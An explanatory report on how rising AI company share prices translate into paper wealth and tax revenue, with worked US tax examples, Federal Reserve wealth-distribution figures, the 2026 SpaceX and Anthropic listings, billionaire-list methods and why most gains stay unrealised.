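# AI share prices, billionaire wealth and tax revenue: how the boom concentrates wealth and what a crash would do to government budgets

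## How does a rise in a share price become wealth, income and tax?

The AI boom has pushed up the share prices of AI companies, enriching their largest shareholders and raising tax receipts for the governments that tax them. But receipts do not move in step with wealth, because tax rules determine what is taxable and when. A share price can treble in a year without producing any tax, and a government can collect millions in tax based on a price that has since collapsed.

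### From a price to paper wealth

A share is a part of a company's ownership. A company's valuation, the total price investors put on it, is the share price times the number of shares. A company with 1 billion shares at $200 each has a valuation of $200 billion. The valuation of a private company, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, is based on its latest sale of shares. If an investor pays $1 billion for 1 percent of a private AI laboratory, the whole laboratory is valued at about $100 billion.

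On an ordinary day only a small part of a company's shares change hands, but the price in those trades sets the market value of all of them. Nobody has paid that total. A company can therefore gain tens of billions of dollars in valuation in an afternoon, but an owner who tried to sell a tenth of it at once would probably drive the price down and raise less than a tenth of the market value.

Paper wealth is the market value of assets that a person owns and has not sold. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the state legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, distinguishes wealth from income in *Proposition 40* (2026), which covers a November 2026 ballot measure to tax billionaires. Wealth is the value of everything a person owns, while income is what a person earns over a set period, such as a year. Net worth is wealth minus debts. A rise in a share price immediately adds to the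 shareholder's net worth. Economists disagree about whether it is also income, but most income taxes do not count it until the shareholder sells.

The tax authority measures the gain at that point from the cost basis, which is usually what the owner originally paid. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *Indexing Capital Gains Taxes for Inflation* (2026), someone buys a stock for $100, sells it ten years later for $150, and has a taxable gain of $50. Until the sale, that $50 is an unrealised gain, a rise in the value of something the owner still holds. The sale turns it into a realised gain.

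### Which events trigger a tax

Several taxes can apply to the wealth a company creates, each triggered by a different event. A higher share price directly affects some of these taxes and has little effect on others.

| Event | Tax | Amount that the tax falls on | Effect of a higher share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner sells shares | Capital-gains tax | Sale price minus cost basis | Larger gain on each share sold |
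| Shares pass to an employee as pay | Income tax and payroll taxes | Market value that day, minus anything the employee paid | Larger taxable pay from the same number of shares |
| A company makes a profit | Corporation tax | Profit after deductions | None directly |
| A company pays a dividend | Income tax on the shareholder | The dividend | None directly |
| A person owns assets on a set date | Wealth tax, where one exists | Net worth, less any exclusions | Larger bill, with no sale needed |
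| An owner dies | Estate tax | Value of the estate above an exemption | Larger estate |

**Sales.** The top US federal tax rate on long-term capital gains, meaning gains on assets held for more than a year, is 23.8 percent. This combines a capital-gains tax of up to 20 percent with a 3.8 percent tax on investment income. The capital-gains rate is 0, 15 or 20 percent depending on the taxpayer's income, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. For 2026, the 20 percent rate starts at $613,700 of taxable income for a married couple filing together, according to Kiplinger's *Updated Capital Gains Tax Thresholds for 2026*. The IRS applies the 3.8 percent tax to couples with incomes above $250,000 and single people with incomes above $200,000. Any state income tax is added to this.

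High earners pay up to 40.8 percent tax on short-term gains, according to McClelland and Hunter's *Taxing Capital Gains of High-income Taxpayers*. An investor who buys an AI stock in January and sells it in June can therefore face a far higher rate than a founder who sells shares held for a decade.

**Pay.** Technology companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, usually through restricted stock units, which are promises to hand over shares at a later date if the employee is still there. Granting the units normally triggers no tax. According to *Equity (Stock)* (2024), an IRS guide for its auditors, the shares become taxable when they vest, meaning when the employee becomes entitled to them. Their full value that day counts as wages.

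Suppose an employer promises an engineer 1,000 shares when the price is $50. If the price is $200 when the shares vest, the engineer has $200,000 of taxable pay, four times what the shares were worth when promised. The IRS (2025) puts the top rate on ordinary income for 2026 at 37 percent, which applies to a single person's income above $640,600. If the engineer's salary already exceeds that level, the federal income tax on the shares is $74,000. At a price of $80 on the vesting day, it would have been $29,600. The engineer owes this tax when the shares vest, even without selling any, whereas a founder can defer tax on gains by holding shares indefinitely.

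Ordinary stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a fixed price, are taxed in a similar way, but at the time the employee uses the option. Some options, however, qualify for capital-gains treatment if the employee holds the shares for at least two years from the grant and one year from the purchase. Employees of some private companies can postpone the income tax for up to five years. Someone who receives shares that have yet to vest can elect, within 30 days, to pay income tax on their value at once. This is attractive when a company is young and its shares are worth almost nothing, because any later growth then counts as capital gain.

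**Profits.** Corporation tax depends on what a company earns, and a company can have an enormous valuation while earning nothing, because investors are paying for profits they expect in later years. If the share price doubles and earnings stay the same, the company owes no more tax. It may even owe less, because it can generally deduct the value of the shares its employees receive. The engineer's $200,000 of wages is also a $200,000 deduction for the employer, so the government loses in corporation tax part of what it gains in income tax, provided the company has profits to set the deduction against.

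A wealth tax applies to what people own, whether or not they sell it. California's Proposition 40 called for a one-time tax of 5 percent of net worth on billionaires who were residents of the state on 1 January 2026. The tax would be due in 2027 and would generally exclude real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. A resident with $20 billion in shares would owe $1 billion without having sold any of them.

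If an owner dies before selling shares, the gain may never be subject to income tax. The heirs' cost basis is the market value at the time of death, so the growth during the owner's lifetime is never taxed as a capital gain. The separate estate tax may still apply, but for deaths in 2026 it exempts the first $15 million.

### One founder and two prices

Suppose a founder holds 100 million shares in an AI company, with a cost basis near zero because the shares were worth almost nothing when the company began. The price rises from $50 to $200. The founder's holding goes from $5 billion to $20 billion:

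100 million × ($200 − $50) = $15 billion of new paper wealth

No federal income tax is due on any of it. Now the founder sells 1 million shares, 1 percent of the holding. The sale brings in $200 million, and since the cost basis is close to zero almost all of that is gain:

1 million × $200 × 23.8% = $47.6 million of federal tax

The tax bill of $47.6 million ignores the lower rates on the first slice of income, which would save the founder only about $50,000. The bill is about 0.3 percent of the $15 billion gain. The founder still has 99 million shares, worth $19.8 billion.

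If the price then drops to $80, those 99 million shares lose almost $11.9 billion in value. The government loses no tax it had already collected, because it had never taxed the gain on those shares, but it does lose future revenue. The next time the founder sells 1 million shares, the gain is $80 million and the federal tax is about $19 million, 60 percent less than before. If the founder waits for a better price and sells only half as many, the tax is about $9.5 million, 80 percent less than before. Capital gains receipts depend on both the share price and the number of shares sold, and both can fall in a downturn.

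An investor who bought 1,000 shares at the top for $200,000 has an unrealised loss of $120,000 when the price falls to $80, although the founder still has a taxable gain on every share at that price. Like an unrealised gain, the loss has no effect on tax until the investor sells. After a sale, it first cancels any capital gains the investor has made elsewhere that year. If losses still exceed gains, the IRS allows the investor to deduct only $3,000 a year from other income, such as wages. The rest becomes a loss carry-forward, which the investor can use against gains in later years. With no other gains, using up the $120,000 loss would take 40 years. An investor who makes gains after the market recovers can use it much faster, and the government then collects less tax on the recovery than the new prices would suggest.

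People who bought partway up are in between. An investor with a cost basis of $100 has a gain of $100 a share when the price is $200 and a loss of $20 when it is $80, so a 60 percent fall in the price eliminates the taxable gain. The same crash can therefore reduce tax receipts by quite different amounts, depending on who is selling. For a given number of shares sold, taxable gains shrink roughly in line with prices if most sellers are founders and early employees with tiny cost bases, but they can disappear if most are recent buyers.

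The engineer with vested shares is in the same position as the recent buyers. The engineer counted $200 a share as income, so the cost basis is $200. An engineer who keeps the shares through the fall has paid tax on $200,000 of income for shares now worth $80,000. The loss is a capital loss, subject to the same $3,000 limit, and does not reduce the income tax on the original pay.

*Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break That Could Cost $1 Trillion* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 3 December that senior White House officials planned to meet the next day to discuss raising the cost basis in line with inflation. No order or proposal text existed at the time, and a 1992 Justice Department opinion holds that the Treasury cannot make this change by regulation. In the Congressional Research Service's example, 2 percent inflation over ten years would raise the $100 basis to $122 and cut the taxable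 gain from $50 to $28. The Service estimates that a version covering assets people already own for at least a year would cost $955 billion in revenue over fiscal years 2026 to 2035, compared with $165 billion for one covering only new purchases. The change would barely help the founder, because a basis of almost zero would stay almost zero after the adjustment.

### How long the money takes to arrive

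The tax on stock-based pay reaches the government faster than any other tax that depends on share prices. Employers withhold it from wages, and an employer that owes $100,000 or more in employment taxes on a single day must deposit them by the next banking day. A jump in an AI company's share price can therefore raise tax receipts within days of the company's next large vesting date.

Capital-gains tax reaches the treasury more slowly. An owner who sells may have to make estimated payments during the year, but settles the final bill with a return filed the year after. A founder who sells at $200 in February 2026 reports the gain on a return in 2027. If the price has dropped to $80 by then, the founder still owes the full $47.6 million, minus any estimated payments already made. A treasury can therefore collect large payments on boom-time gains some months into a crash, so its receipts are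 a poor guide to current prices.

Owners owe tax on a gain only when they sell, which gives them some control over when they pay it, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Boundaries on the Long-Run Realization Response to Changes in Capital Gains Taxes* (2025). Among realised gains, the average holding period is about five years, and the Congressional Research Service estimates that owners never realise about 40 percent of gains. These figures cover all kinds of assets, and holders of AI shares may behave differently. Founders in particular have reasons to keep control of their companies. Still, part of a gain from 2026 may not produce any tax until the 2030s, and another part may never produce any.

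A rise or fall in share prices changes shareholders' wealth immediately. It affects tax revenue later, through share sales, pay and profits. The delay ranges from a day for some wages to decades for a founder's shares.

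## How does the AI boom concentrate wealth, and how large are the gains?

When the founder's shares rose from $50 to $200 each, a saver with ten shares in the same company gained $1,500 and the founder gained $15 billion, though the percentage gain was the same. Shareholders gain from a rising price in proportion to what they already own, so who gains from the AI boom depends mostly on who held the shares before it began.

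### Who owns American shares

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates every quarter how wealth is divided among households. It starts from national totals for each kind of asset and splits them among households using a detailed survey that it repeats every three years. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of households held 50.9 percent of corporate shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half held 0.6 percent, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). According to Osmonbekov's *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (2026), the richest 0.1 percent, 136,779 households, had $16.2 trillion of shares and funds, and the rest of the top 1 percent, nine times as many households, had $16.7 trillion.

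We can use those figures to estimate what everyone else holds and how much each group would gain if all share prices rose 10 percent.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Number | Shares and funds held | Part of the total | Average holding | Average gain from a 10% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent | 137,000 | $16.2 trillion | 25% | $118 million | $11.8 million |
| Rest of the top 1 percent | 1.2 million | $16.7 trillion | 26% | $13.6 million | $1.4 million |
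| Next 49 percent | 67 million | $31.3 trillion | 48% | $467,000 | $47,000 |
| Bottom half | 68 million | $0.4 trillion | 0.6% | $5,700 | $570 |

The average in the third row covers families ranging from those with a few thousand dollars in a fund to those just short of the top 1 percent. The Fed counts workplace retirement plans separately, so many middle households are more exposed to share prices than the table shows.

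The figure for the bottom half is uncertain. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026), as updated in June, put it at 1.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and at 1.0 or 1.1 percent in each of the previous four quarters. A drop of nearly half in three months is more likely to reflect a revision in the Fed's September update than a real fall. At the higher figure, the average holding in the bottom half is about $10,400, and a 10 percent rise in share prices adds about $1,000, still a tiny fraction of what the top receives.

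Larger holdings make for larger gains in dollars, but that alone would leave each household's share of total wealth where it was. Wealth shares move because rich households keep a bigger part of their wealth in shares. Take two households. One has $9 million, of which $6 million is in shares. The other has $1 million, nearly all of it a house, with $100,000 in shares. Between them they own $10 million, and the richer one has 90 percent of it. Now share prices rise by half while house prices stay flat:

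Richer household: $9 million + 50% × $6 million = $12 million

Poorer household: $1 million + 50% × $0.1 million = $1.05 million

Richer household's share: 12 ÷ 13.05 = 92%

The poorer household is $50,000 better off, but it now holds 8 percent of the pair's combined wealth, down from 10 percent. Had it kept two-thirds of its money in shares, as the richer one does, both households' wealth would have grown by a third and the split would still be 90 to 10. If share prices now fell by a third, both households would return to their starting wealth.

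American households as a whole look like a milder version of this. The top 0.1 percent holds about 58 percent of its wealth in shares and funds, on Osmonbekov's figures, against roughly 35 percent for all households together. If share prices rise 10 percent and nothing else changes, the top group's wealth grows 5.8 percent and total wealth 3.5 percent, raising the group's share of US household wealth from 15 percent to about 15.3 percent. Its actual share rose by half a percentage point between the first and second quarters of 2026. Price moves also matter more than they used to, because shares made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, against about 27 percent at the height of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

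These figures don't show how much of the gains came from AI. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that nobody can tell from the Fed's data whether the top 0.1 percent owns more AI shares than the rest of the top 1 percent, because the Fed assumes that every group holds the same mix of stocks. If the very rich hold a larger share of their stocks in AI companies, as founders of those companies do, the Fed's estimates understate how much the boom has favoured them.

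### Founders' stakes

*California Billionaires* (Boll, Saez and Zucman, 2026) tracks the wealth of individual billionaires in the state, including founders, using Forbes data and the shareholdings that company insiders must report to the US stock-market regulator. California's billionaires had $843 billion at the end of 2022 and $2,055 billion at the end of 2025, a rise of 144 percent. Saez also gave unpaid advice on the design of Proposition 40, the billionaire tax.

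Four men account for $673 billion of the $1,212 billion gain. The combined wealth of Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia rose 322 percent, from $209 billion to $882 billion, while the state's other billionaires gained about 85 percent. The four had 97 percent of their wealth in the companies they founded or run. An index fund holding the whole market would have included the same companies, but also hundreds of others that did much less well.

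The starting date somewhat inflates these numbers. Technology shares had slumped during 2022, and Boll and colleagues' long series has a peak in 2021, so part of the three-year gain was a recovery of earlier losses.

### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

Two of the largest fortunes or groups of fortunes of 2026 became visible when private companies listed on the stock exchange. In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the general public for the first time, and the shares then have a daily price.

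SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, went public on 12 June 2026. It sold shares at $135 each and raised $75 billion, then the largest sum on record for a public listing, according to *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (Associated Press, 2026). Betz and Revell (2026) reported in *SpaceX makes historic debut; Musk solidifies status as world’s first trillionaire* that this price valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. Forbes then put Musk's fortune, including his stake in the carmaker Tesla, at $1.1 trillion.

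The Associated Press also spoke to Yordys Coro, an IT contractor in Miami whose $14,000 of SpaceX shares rose 21 percent to $17,000 within a few hours. The same percentage gain on Musk's stake, roughly two-fifths of a company valued at $1.77 trillion, is more than $150 billion. He also holds 82 percent of a special class of shares that gives him control of the company's decisions. Hiive, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that the listing made more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires and left about 400 of them with over $100 million each, according to Space Daily's *In a single afternoon on the Nasdaq* (2026). SpaceX had lost $8.7 billion between the start of 2025 and the end of March 2026, and analysts at the research firm Morningstar called the offering "significantly overvalued".

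Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, broke SpaceX's record five months later. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and raised $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion when the banks running the sale bought more shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, closed at $97.17 and fell to about $89 the day after, a fifth below the opening price, according to the newsletter essay *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). Fortune later reported that the shares were below $83 within a week of the listing and about 45 percent above it by 4 December.

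Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares. At the $85 share price that Quiroz-Gutierrez used, each founder's stake is worth about $20 billion, and the seven stakes together are worth $142 billion. The founders own a small part of the company but control 50.1 percent of its votes.

The outside investors began buying long before the public could. In March 2025 the venture capital firm Lightspeed led a private sale of $3.5 billion in shares that valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The investment firm Iconiq has put in more than $6 billion since 2025 and has a stake worth over $26 billion. Sound Ventures turned $435 million into about $7 billion. US rules reserve most private share sales for institutions and for individuals with a high income or more than $1 million apart from their home, so ordinary savers could not have bought at those prices. Some of the profit reaches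 them indirectly, since pension funds and university endowments invest in venture funds, but venture fund managers usually keep around a fifth of it.

Amazon and Google own more of Anthropic than its founders do, with stakes that were worth about $316 billion. That gain belongs to the two companies' shareholders. If they resemble American shareholders in general, about a quarter of it, or nearly $80 billion, went to the richest 0.1 percent of households, and perhaps $2 billion went to the bottom half.

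Stock-based pay spreads ownership from Anthropic's seven founders to thousands of staff, and moves a few thousand households into the top 1 percent. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and the average stake among those who did not found the company was worth more than $44 million at the offering price, according to Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*. A private-markets firm estimated that 598 of them had at least $100 million each. A few days earlier, Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, had put the number at 400 or more, so these estimates have a wide margin. The average is a poor measure of a typical employee's stake, because those 598 people alone would hold at least $60 billion of the employees' combined $230 billion or so. Still, it is well above the roughly $26 million held by the average household in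 the top 1 percent but outside the top 0.1 percent.

The listing added perhaps $170 billion in a day, on paper, to the holdings of Anthropic's founders and staff, who lost some of that gain the next day. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values the founders' holdings at about $99 billion at the last private price, which implies about $58 a share. At that price, the founders' and staff's combined holdings were worth about $260 billion before the listing, compared with $433 billion at the first close. The headline on Fore's article, which had the staff gaining $430 billion "overnight", is wrong because most of that value existed before the listing.

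The $433 billion comes from a chart that Steven Rattner, an investor who ran President Obama's car-industry task force, posted on the day of the listing. It compared the stakes of Anthropic's founders and employees with the $432 billion combined net worth of the poorest third of the country's households, some 45 million families.

The arithmetic is sound, as far as one can check it, but the comparison needs careful reading. Many families in the bottom third owe about as much as they own, and the whole group's $432 billion comes to $9,600 a family. A young doctor with student loans ranks in that third, below a person with $1,000 in the bank and no debts. So a very small fortune already exceeds the combined wealth of millions of indebted households, and would have done so in any decade. Rattner also compared the staff's stakes before tax with the households' wealth after debts, and much of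 the staff's holding will be taxable pay when it vests.

Which side is ahead also depends heavily on the share price. The day after Rattner's post, the price fell 8.5 percent and the staff total dropped to just under $400 billion, behind the households again. (Fore gives a figure closer to $350 billion at $88 a share, but the number of shares behind Rattner's total would make it about $390 billion.) At the 4 December price, the same holdings would be worth around $535 billion. Counting only shares and funds, the bottom half of American households own about $390 billion on the Fed's second-quarter figure, less than Anthropic's staff had at the first close, but $710 billion on the older figure of 1.1 percent, which is well ahead of the staff.

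### What the rich lists report

Forbes values every billionaire's fortune on one day early in the year. Its 2026 list has 3,428 people with a total of $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. Bloomberg, which updates its index of the 500 richest people daily, estimated that they gained $2.2 trillion in 2025. The newest count, published by the Swiss bank UBS (2026) on 3 December, found 3,302 billionaires in 47 markets with $19.7 trillion, up from $15.8 trillion. Forbes and UBS use different dates and cover different sets of countries, but both found a rise of about 25 percent in a year.

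Part of the 25 percent rise comes from new billionaires joining the list. UBS counted 13 percent more billionaires than the year before, and a person whose fortune grows from $950 million to $1.05 billion adds the whole $1.05 billion to the total, although the gain was only $100 million. The average billionaire's wealth rose about 10 percent, from $5.4 billion in 2025 to $6.0 billion in 2026. The gain for a fixed group of people lies somewhere between 10 and 25 percent, because newcomers at the bottom of the list raise the total but lower the average.

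Forbes counts 86 billionaires whose fortunes it attributes to AI. They are 2.5 percent of the people on its list and hold $2.9 trillion, or 14 percent of the money. Even if all 86 had started the year with nothing, their fortunes would explain $2.9 trillion of the $4 trillion rise, and the true share must be much smaller. UBS identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who put large sums and much of their time into ambitious and uncertain ventures. It attributes nearly 40 percent of their $5.6 trillion, or about $2.2 trillion, to AI.

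The regional figures are a further reason for caution about attributing the gains to AI. UBS found that billionaire wealth grew by between 22 and 26 percent in each of three regions: the Americas, Asia-Pacific, and Europe with the Middle East and Africa. The United States has 44 percent of the wealth and nearly two-thirds of the moonshot wealth, so a boom confined to American AI companies should have left the other regions further behind. AI spending does reach Asian chipmakers, and exchange rates affect dollar totals, but growth this even suggests that broader causes, such as a strong year for shares nearly everywhere and inheritance, account for much of the increase. UBS found that billionaires with inherited fortunes were the fastest-growing group, up from 860 to 1,001.

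### How far to trust the lists

Billionaire lists are most accurate for wealth held in listed shares. Anyone who owns 5 percent or more of a listed American company, and every director and senior executive, must report the holding, so outsiders can multiply the number of shares by the share price. Boll and colleagues call this wealth extremely well measured. Listed shares made up 65 percent of California billionaires' wealth in 2025, up from 47 percent in 2022, because the listed technology companies had grown so much.

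The other 35 percent is mostly stakes in private companies, whose value the compilers have to estimate. These estimates can be much too low. In late October 2026, the stakes of Anthropic's founders were worth about $99 billion at the last private price, and within four weeks they were worth $142 billion or more at the market price. A list compiled in October would have understated their value by almost a third. Estimates can also be too high, because investors in a late private sale often get extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company fails, and the price they pay overstates what a founder's ordinary shares would fetch.

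Estimates of even a listed company's value can differ widely. The Associated Press valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at its first close, while Quiroz-Gutierrez valued it at around $1.1 trillion a day later. The share price had fallen by an eighth in between, which leaves a gap of about $400 billion, more than the combined stakes of Amazon and Google. The most likely explanation is that only one of the estimates included the options and unvested shares promised to employees.

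Debts are even harder to count, because a billionaire can borrow against shares without telling the public, and the lists can subtract only the loans their compilers know about. The lists also don't subtract pledged donations. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would cut each fortune from about $20 billion to $4 billion, but the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing, so a rich list has good reason to count the whole amount. It can also be unclear where a billionaire lives. Forbes listed Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, as a Californian until January 2026, although he had declared Florida his home in May 2023. Boll and colleagues later had to remove his fortune from their California totals.

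Whether to call a fortune an "AI fortune" is a matter of judgement. Huang's is an easy case, since Nvidia's sales of AI chips have driven its growth. Google and Meta still earn most of their money from advertising, and their share prices would have risen by some amount without AI. Musk's SpaceX launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, but it has also owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, since February 2026, as International Business Times UK has reported, and it told investors that it would compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Musk's $1.1 trillion is equal to more than a third of Forbes's AI total, so the decision to include or exclude him changes the combined wealth of "AI billionaires" more than any plausible error about the private companies would.

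Fortunes also shrink. February 2026 was a bad month for the technology billionaires. According to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026), the group's holdings fell by about $350 billion in the first quarter, from $13.7 trillion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 trillion at the end of March. The June figure of $16.2 trillion comes from a later release, so revisions may again explain some of the apparent rise of nearly $3 trillion in a single quarter.

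### How much of the concentration is older than AI?

Most of the rise in US wealth concentration since 1989 almost certainly came before the AI boom. The top 1 percent held 22.8 percent of household wealth in 1989, 30.9 percent at the end of 2024 and 32.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the Fed's series began, as Herbst reports. The bottom half's share fell from 3.5 percent to 2.4 and then to 2.3. The last eighteen months account for 1.6 points of the top 1 percent's 9.7-point gain, or about a sixth. Counting from 2023, when the boom began, would raise that fraction, though almost certainly not past half. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that concentration levelled off in the late 2010s and early 2020s and then rose again, mainly because of three straight years of large stock-market gains.

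The recent change looks more dramatic in dollars. Between the end of 2024 and mid-2026, the wealth of the top 1 percent grew 22 percent, from $49.3 trillion to $60.3 trillion, while that of the bottom half grew 10 percent, from $3.9 trillion to $4.3 trillion. The top 1 percent started with more than twelve times as much. Saez told CT Mirror (2026) that the stock market boom was the primary driver of the current spike. In the same article, the French inequality economist Thomas Piketty blamed government policy and thought that politics could reverse the trend quickly. The two explanations seem compatible, since Saez was speaking of the last few years and Piketty of the long run.

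Boll and colleagues track the wealth of a fixed fraction of families, the richest 0.0002 percent, so people crossing the billion-dollar line don't distort the trend. This group is now about 400 families nationally and 45 in California. In the early 1980s its wealth equaled about 2 percent of annual economic output, both nationally and in the state. By 2026 it was 23.5 percent nationally and 36 percent in California. After inflation, the Californian group's wealth grew by 8.5 percent a year, while average family income grew by 1.4 percent.

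The series peaks with the stock market, in 2000, 2007, 2021 and now, but it also rises between those peaks, and Boll and colleagues conclude that the trend does not depend on booms and busts. They seem right about the direction but seem to overstate the size a little, because their series begins in 1982, near a low point for American shares, and ends in 2026, near a record. The choice of dates cannot account for the whole gap, though. The Californian group's wealth multiplied about 36 times in those years, and halving it would still leave an 18-fold increase, while average income doubled.

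Most of the rise in billionaire wealth came before the AI boom, but California's billionaires as a group are the exception. Their wealth rose from 23 percent of the state's annual output in 2022 to 52 percent in July 2026, so more than half of the current level was added during the boom. These figures count everyone above $1 billion, so newcomers inflate the increase a bit. Because California depends on taxing high incomes, this recent, volatile gain matters more to the state than the slow national trend.

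The share of US wealth held by the top 0.01 percent, fewer than 20,000 families, is often quoted but harder to use. Reports of Saez and Zucman's long-run series put it at 12.1 percent in 2025. Nunes's newsletter essay *The Great Reconcentration* gives about 12 percent, up from 4 percent before the mid-2000s, but a reader commented that its chart divides wealth by national income, not total wealth. If the reader is right, the 12 percent must describe a far smaller group, because the richest 400 families alone have wealth equal to 23.5 percent of output. If it is a share of wealth, it comes to some $22 trillion, about four-fifths of what the Fed attributes to the entire top 0.1 percent. That would require either extraordinary concentration within the top 0.1 percent or a large difference in method between the two sources.

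Saez and Zucman estimate wealth from the income on tax returns. Equitable Growth's *Defining top wealth and income thresholds for U.S. tax policy* explains the procedure with a bond: if a taxpayer reports $200 of interest and bonds pay 5 percent, the bond must be worth $4,000. But if rich people earn 8 percent on their bonds, the same $200 implies a bond worth only $2,500, so applying one rate to everybody makes the rich look richer than they are. Critics have argued that early versions of the series overstated top wealth for this reason. Relying on income alone could instead understate the wealth of AI founders. Page and Brin sold no Google shares and received no dividends or pay from the company in 2019, 2020 and 2023, so this approach would have found none of their Google wealth in those years. The 12.1 percent is best treated as a high estimate, and the Fed's 15 percent for the whole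 top 0.1 percent is the safer figure.

The wealth gap inside the top 1 percent gives some idea of how much of the recent concentration comes from the boom and could disappear with it. Osmonbekov compared the average wealth of households in the top 0.1 percent with that of households in the rest of the top 1 percent. The ratio was 6.5 in early 1998, during the internet boom, and fell to about 5 by early 2003, after the crash. It rose to 6.3 by late 2007, was 6.2 at the end of 2019 and is now 7.7, the highest since the series began in 1989. Zwick told her that he sees the current gap more as a product of particular economic shocks than of a deep change in the economy.

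## Why is so much of the gain unrealised, and does it count as income?

Between the start of 2019 and the end of 2025, the fortunes of Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang grew by $723 billion. Boll and colleagues added up their reported share sales and found $11.8 billion of realised gains, or 1.6 percent of the increase. Their companies paid out only 3.7 percent of after-tax profits as dividends, and the four earned another $2.3 billion in pay, mostly stock options, which left nearly all the rest of the increase unrealised.

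From 2014 to 2018, the combined wealth of three other billionaires, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Warren Buffett, rose by more than $137 billion. They reported $5.7 billion of income on their tax returns for those years, about 4 percent of the rise. Fox and Liscow (2024) cite these figures from the news organisation ProPublica in *How Much Do Unrealized Gains and Borrowing Reduce the Income Taxes*.

### Why owners hold

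A founder who sells shares can lose control of the company. Many technology founders hold a special class of shares with ten votes each, which turn into ordinary one-vote shares when the founder sells them. Suppose a founder has 100 million of these and other investors have 900 million ordinary shares. The founder owns 10 percent of the company but casts 53 percent of the votes. After selling 10 million shares, the founder would have 900 million votes against 910 million and lose the majority. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so if their shares work this way, they could sell very few before losing their majority.

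Most insiders cannot sell their shares immediately after a listing. Their contracts with the banks that run the offering usually bar sales for about 180 days, known as a lock-up, so that insiders' shares don't flood the new market. A 180-day lock-up would end around 9 December 2026 for SpaceX's insiders and in mid-May 2027 for Anthropic's, though companies often negotiate an earlier release for part of the stock. An employee's paper gain can therefore disappear before the employee can sell. After the lock-up, the US stock-market regulator generally limits what a company's executives and controlling shareholders may sell in any three months to 1 percent of the shares or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is larger.

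A big sale also lowers the value of the seller's remaining shares. Suppose an owner with $20 billion of stock sells $2 billion of it, and the sale lowers the share price by 10 percent, partly because other investors wonder what the owner knows. The sale brings in a little under $2 billion before tax, but the remaining $18 billion of stock is now worth $16.2 billion, a paper loss almost as large as the amount raised.

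Then there is tax. An owner who pays only at the point of sale keeps the whole gain invested until then, as though the government had lent out the tax bill without interest. Fox and Liscow work out what this is worth. If an asset grows 8 percent a year for eight years, a 20 percent tax at the end costs the owner about as much as a 16 percent tax collected every year. Over 30 years the advantage is much larger:

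$100 × 1.08³⁰ = $1,006

$1,006 − 20% × $906 = $825

An investment that grew 7.3 percent a year, tax-free, would also reach $825. The tax therefore reduced the 8 percent annual return by 0.7 points, an effective rate of about 9 percent.

Tax discourages owners from selling shares to invest in something else, which economists call the lock-in effect. A founder with a cost basis near zero who sells $100 of shares has $76.20 left after federal tax, and a Californian who also pays the state's top rate of 13.3 percent has about $63. If the founder had kept the shares until death, no income tax would ever have been due on the gain. To match the value of the old shares after 20 years, the new investment would have to beat them by about 1.4 percent a year, or 2.3 percent for the Californian. A founder may therefore hold a dangerous amount of one company's stock purely for tax reasons.

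### The reset at death

Deferring the tax works like a long interest-free loan, and the reset of the cost basis at death means the loan is never repaid. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Gains Taxation and Deferral* (2022) notes that the reset matters most to wealthy investors who have other money to live on and plan to leave assets to their children. It applies only to bequests. If a living parent gives shares to a child, the child takes over the parent's cost basis, according to the Tax Policy Center. If a founder gives a child $1 billion of shares with a basis of zero and the child sells them, the child owes $238 million in federal tax, compared with nothing if the child had inherited them.

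Shareholders who give shares to charity also avoid tax on the gain, and they can usually deduct the gift, up to 30 percent of income in a year. Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang gave $17.4 billion of shares to foundations and donor funds between 2019 and 2025, one and a half times the gains they realised.

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimates that the reset of basis at death will cost $73 billion in 2026, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. Ending it would raise far less at first, because heirs, like founders, pay only when they sell. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Treatment of Capital Gains at Death* cites a 2020 Congressional Budget Office estimate that making heirs take over the old basis would raise $110 billion over ten years, but only $1.2 billion in the first year. Tax Foundation's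 *Eliminate Step-Up in Basis on Capital Gains at Death* gives a newer ten-year estimate of $206 billion.

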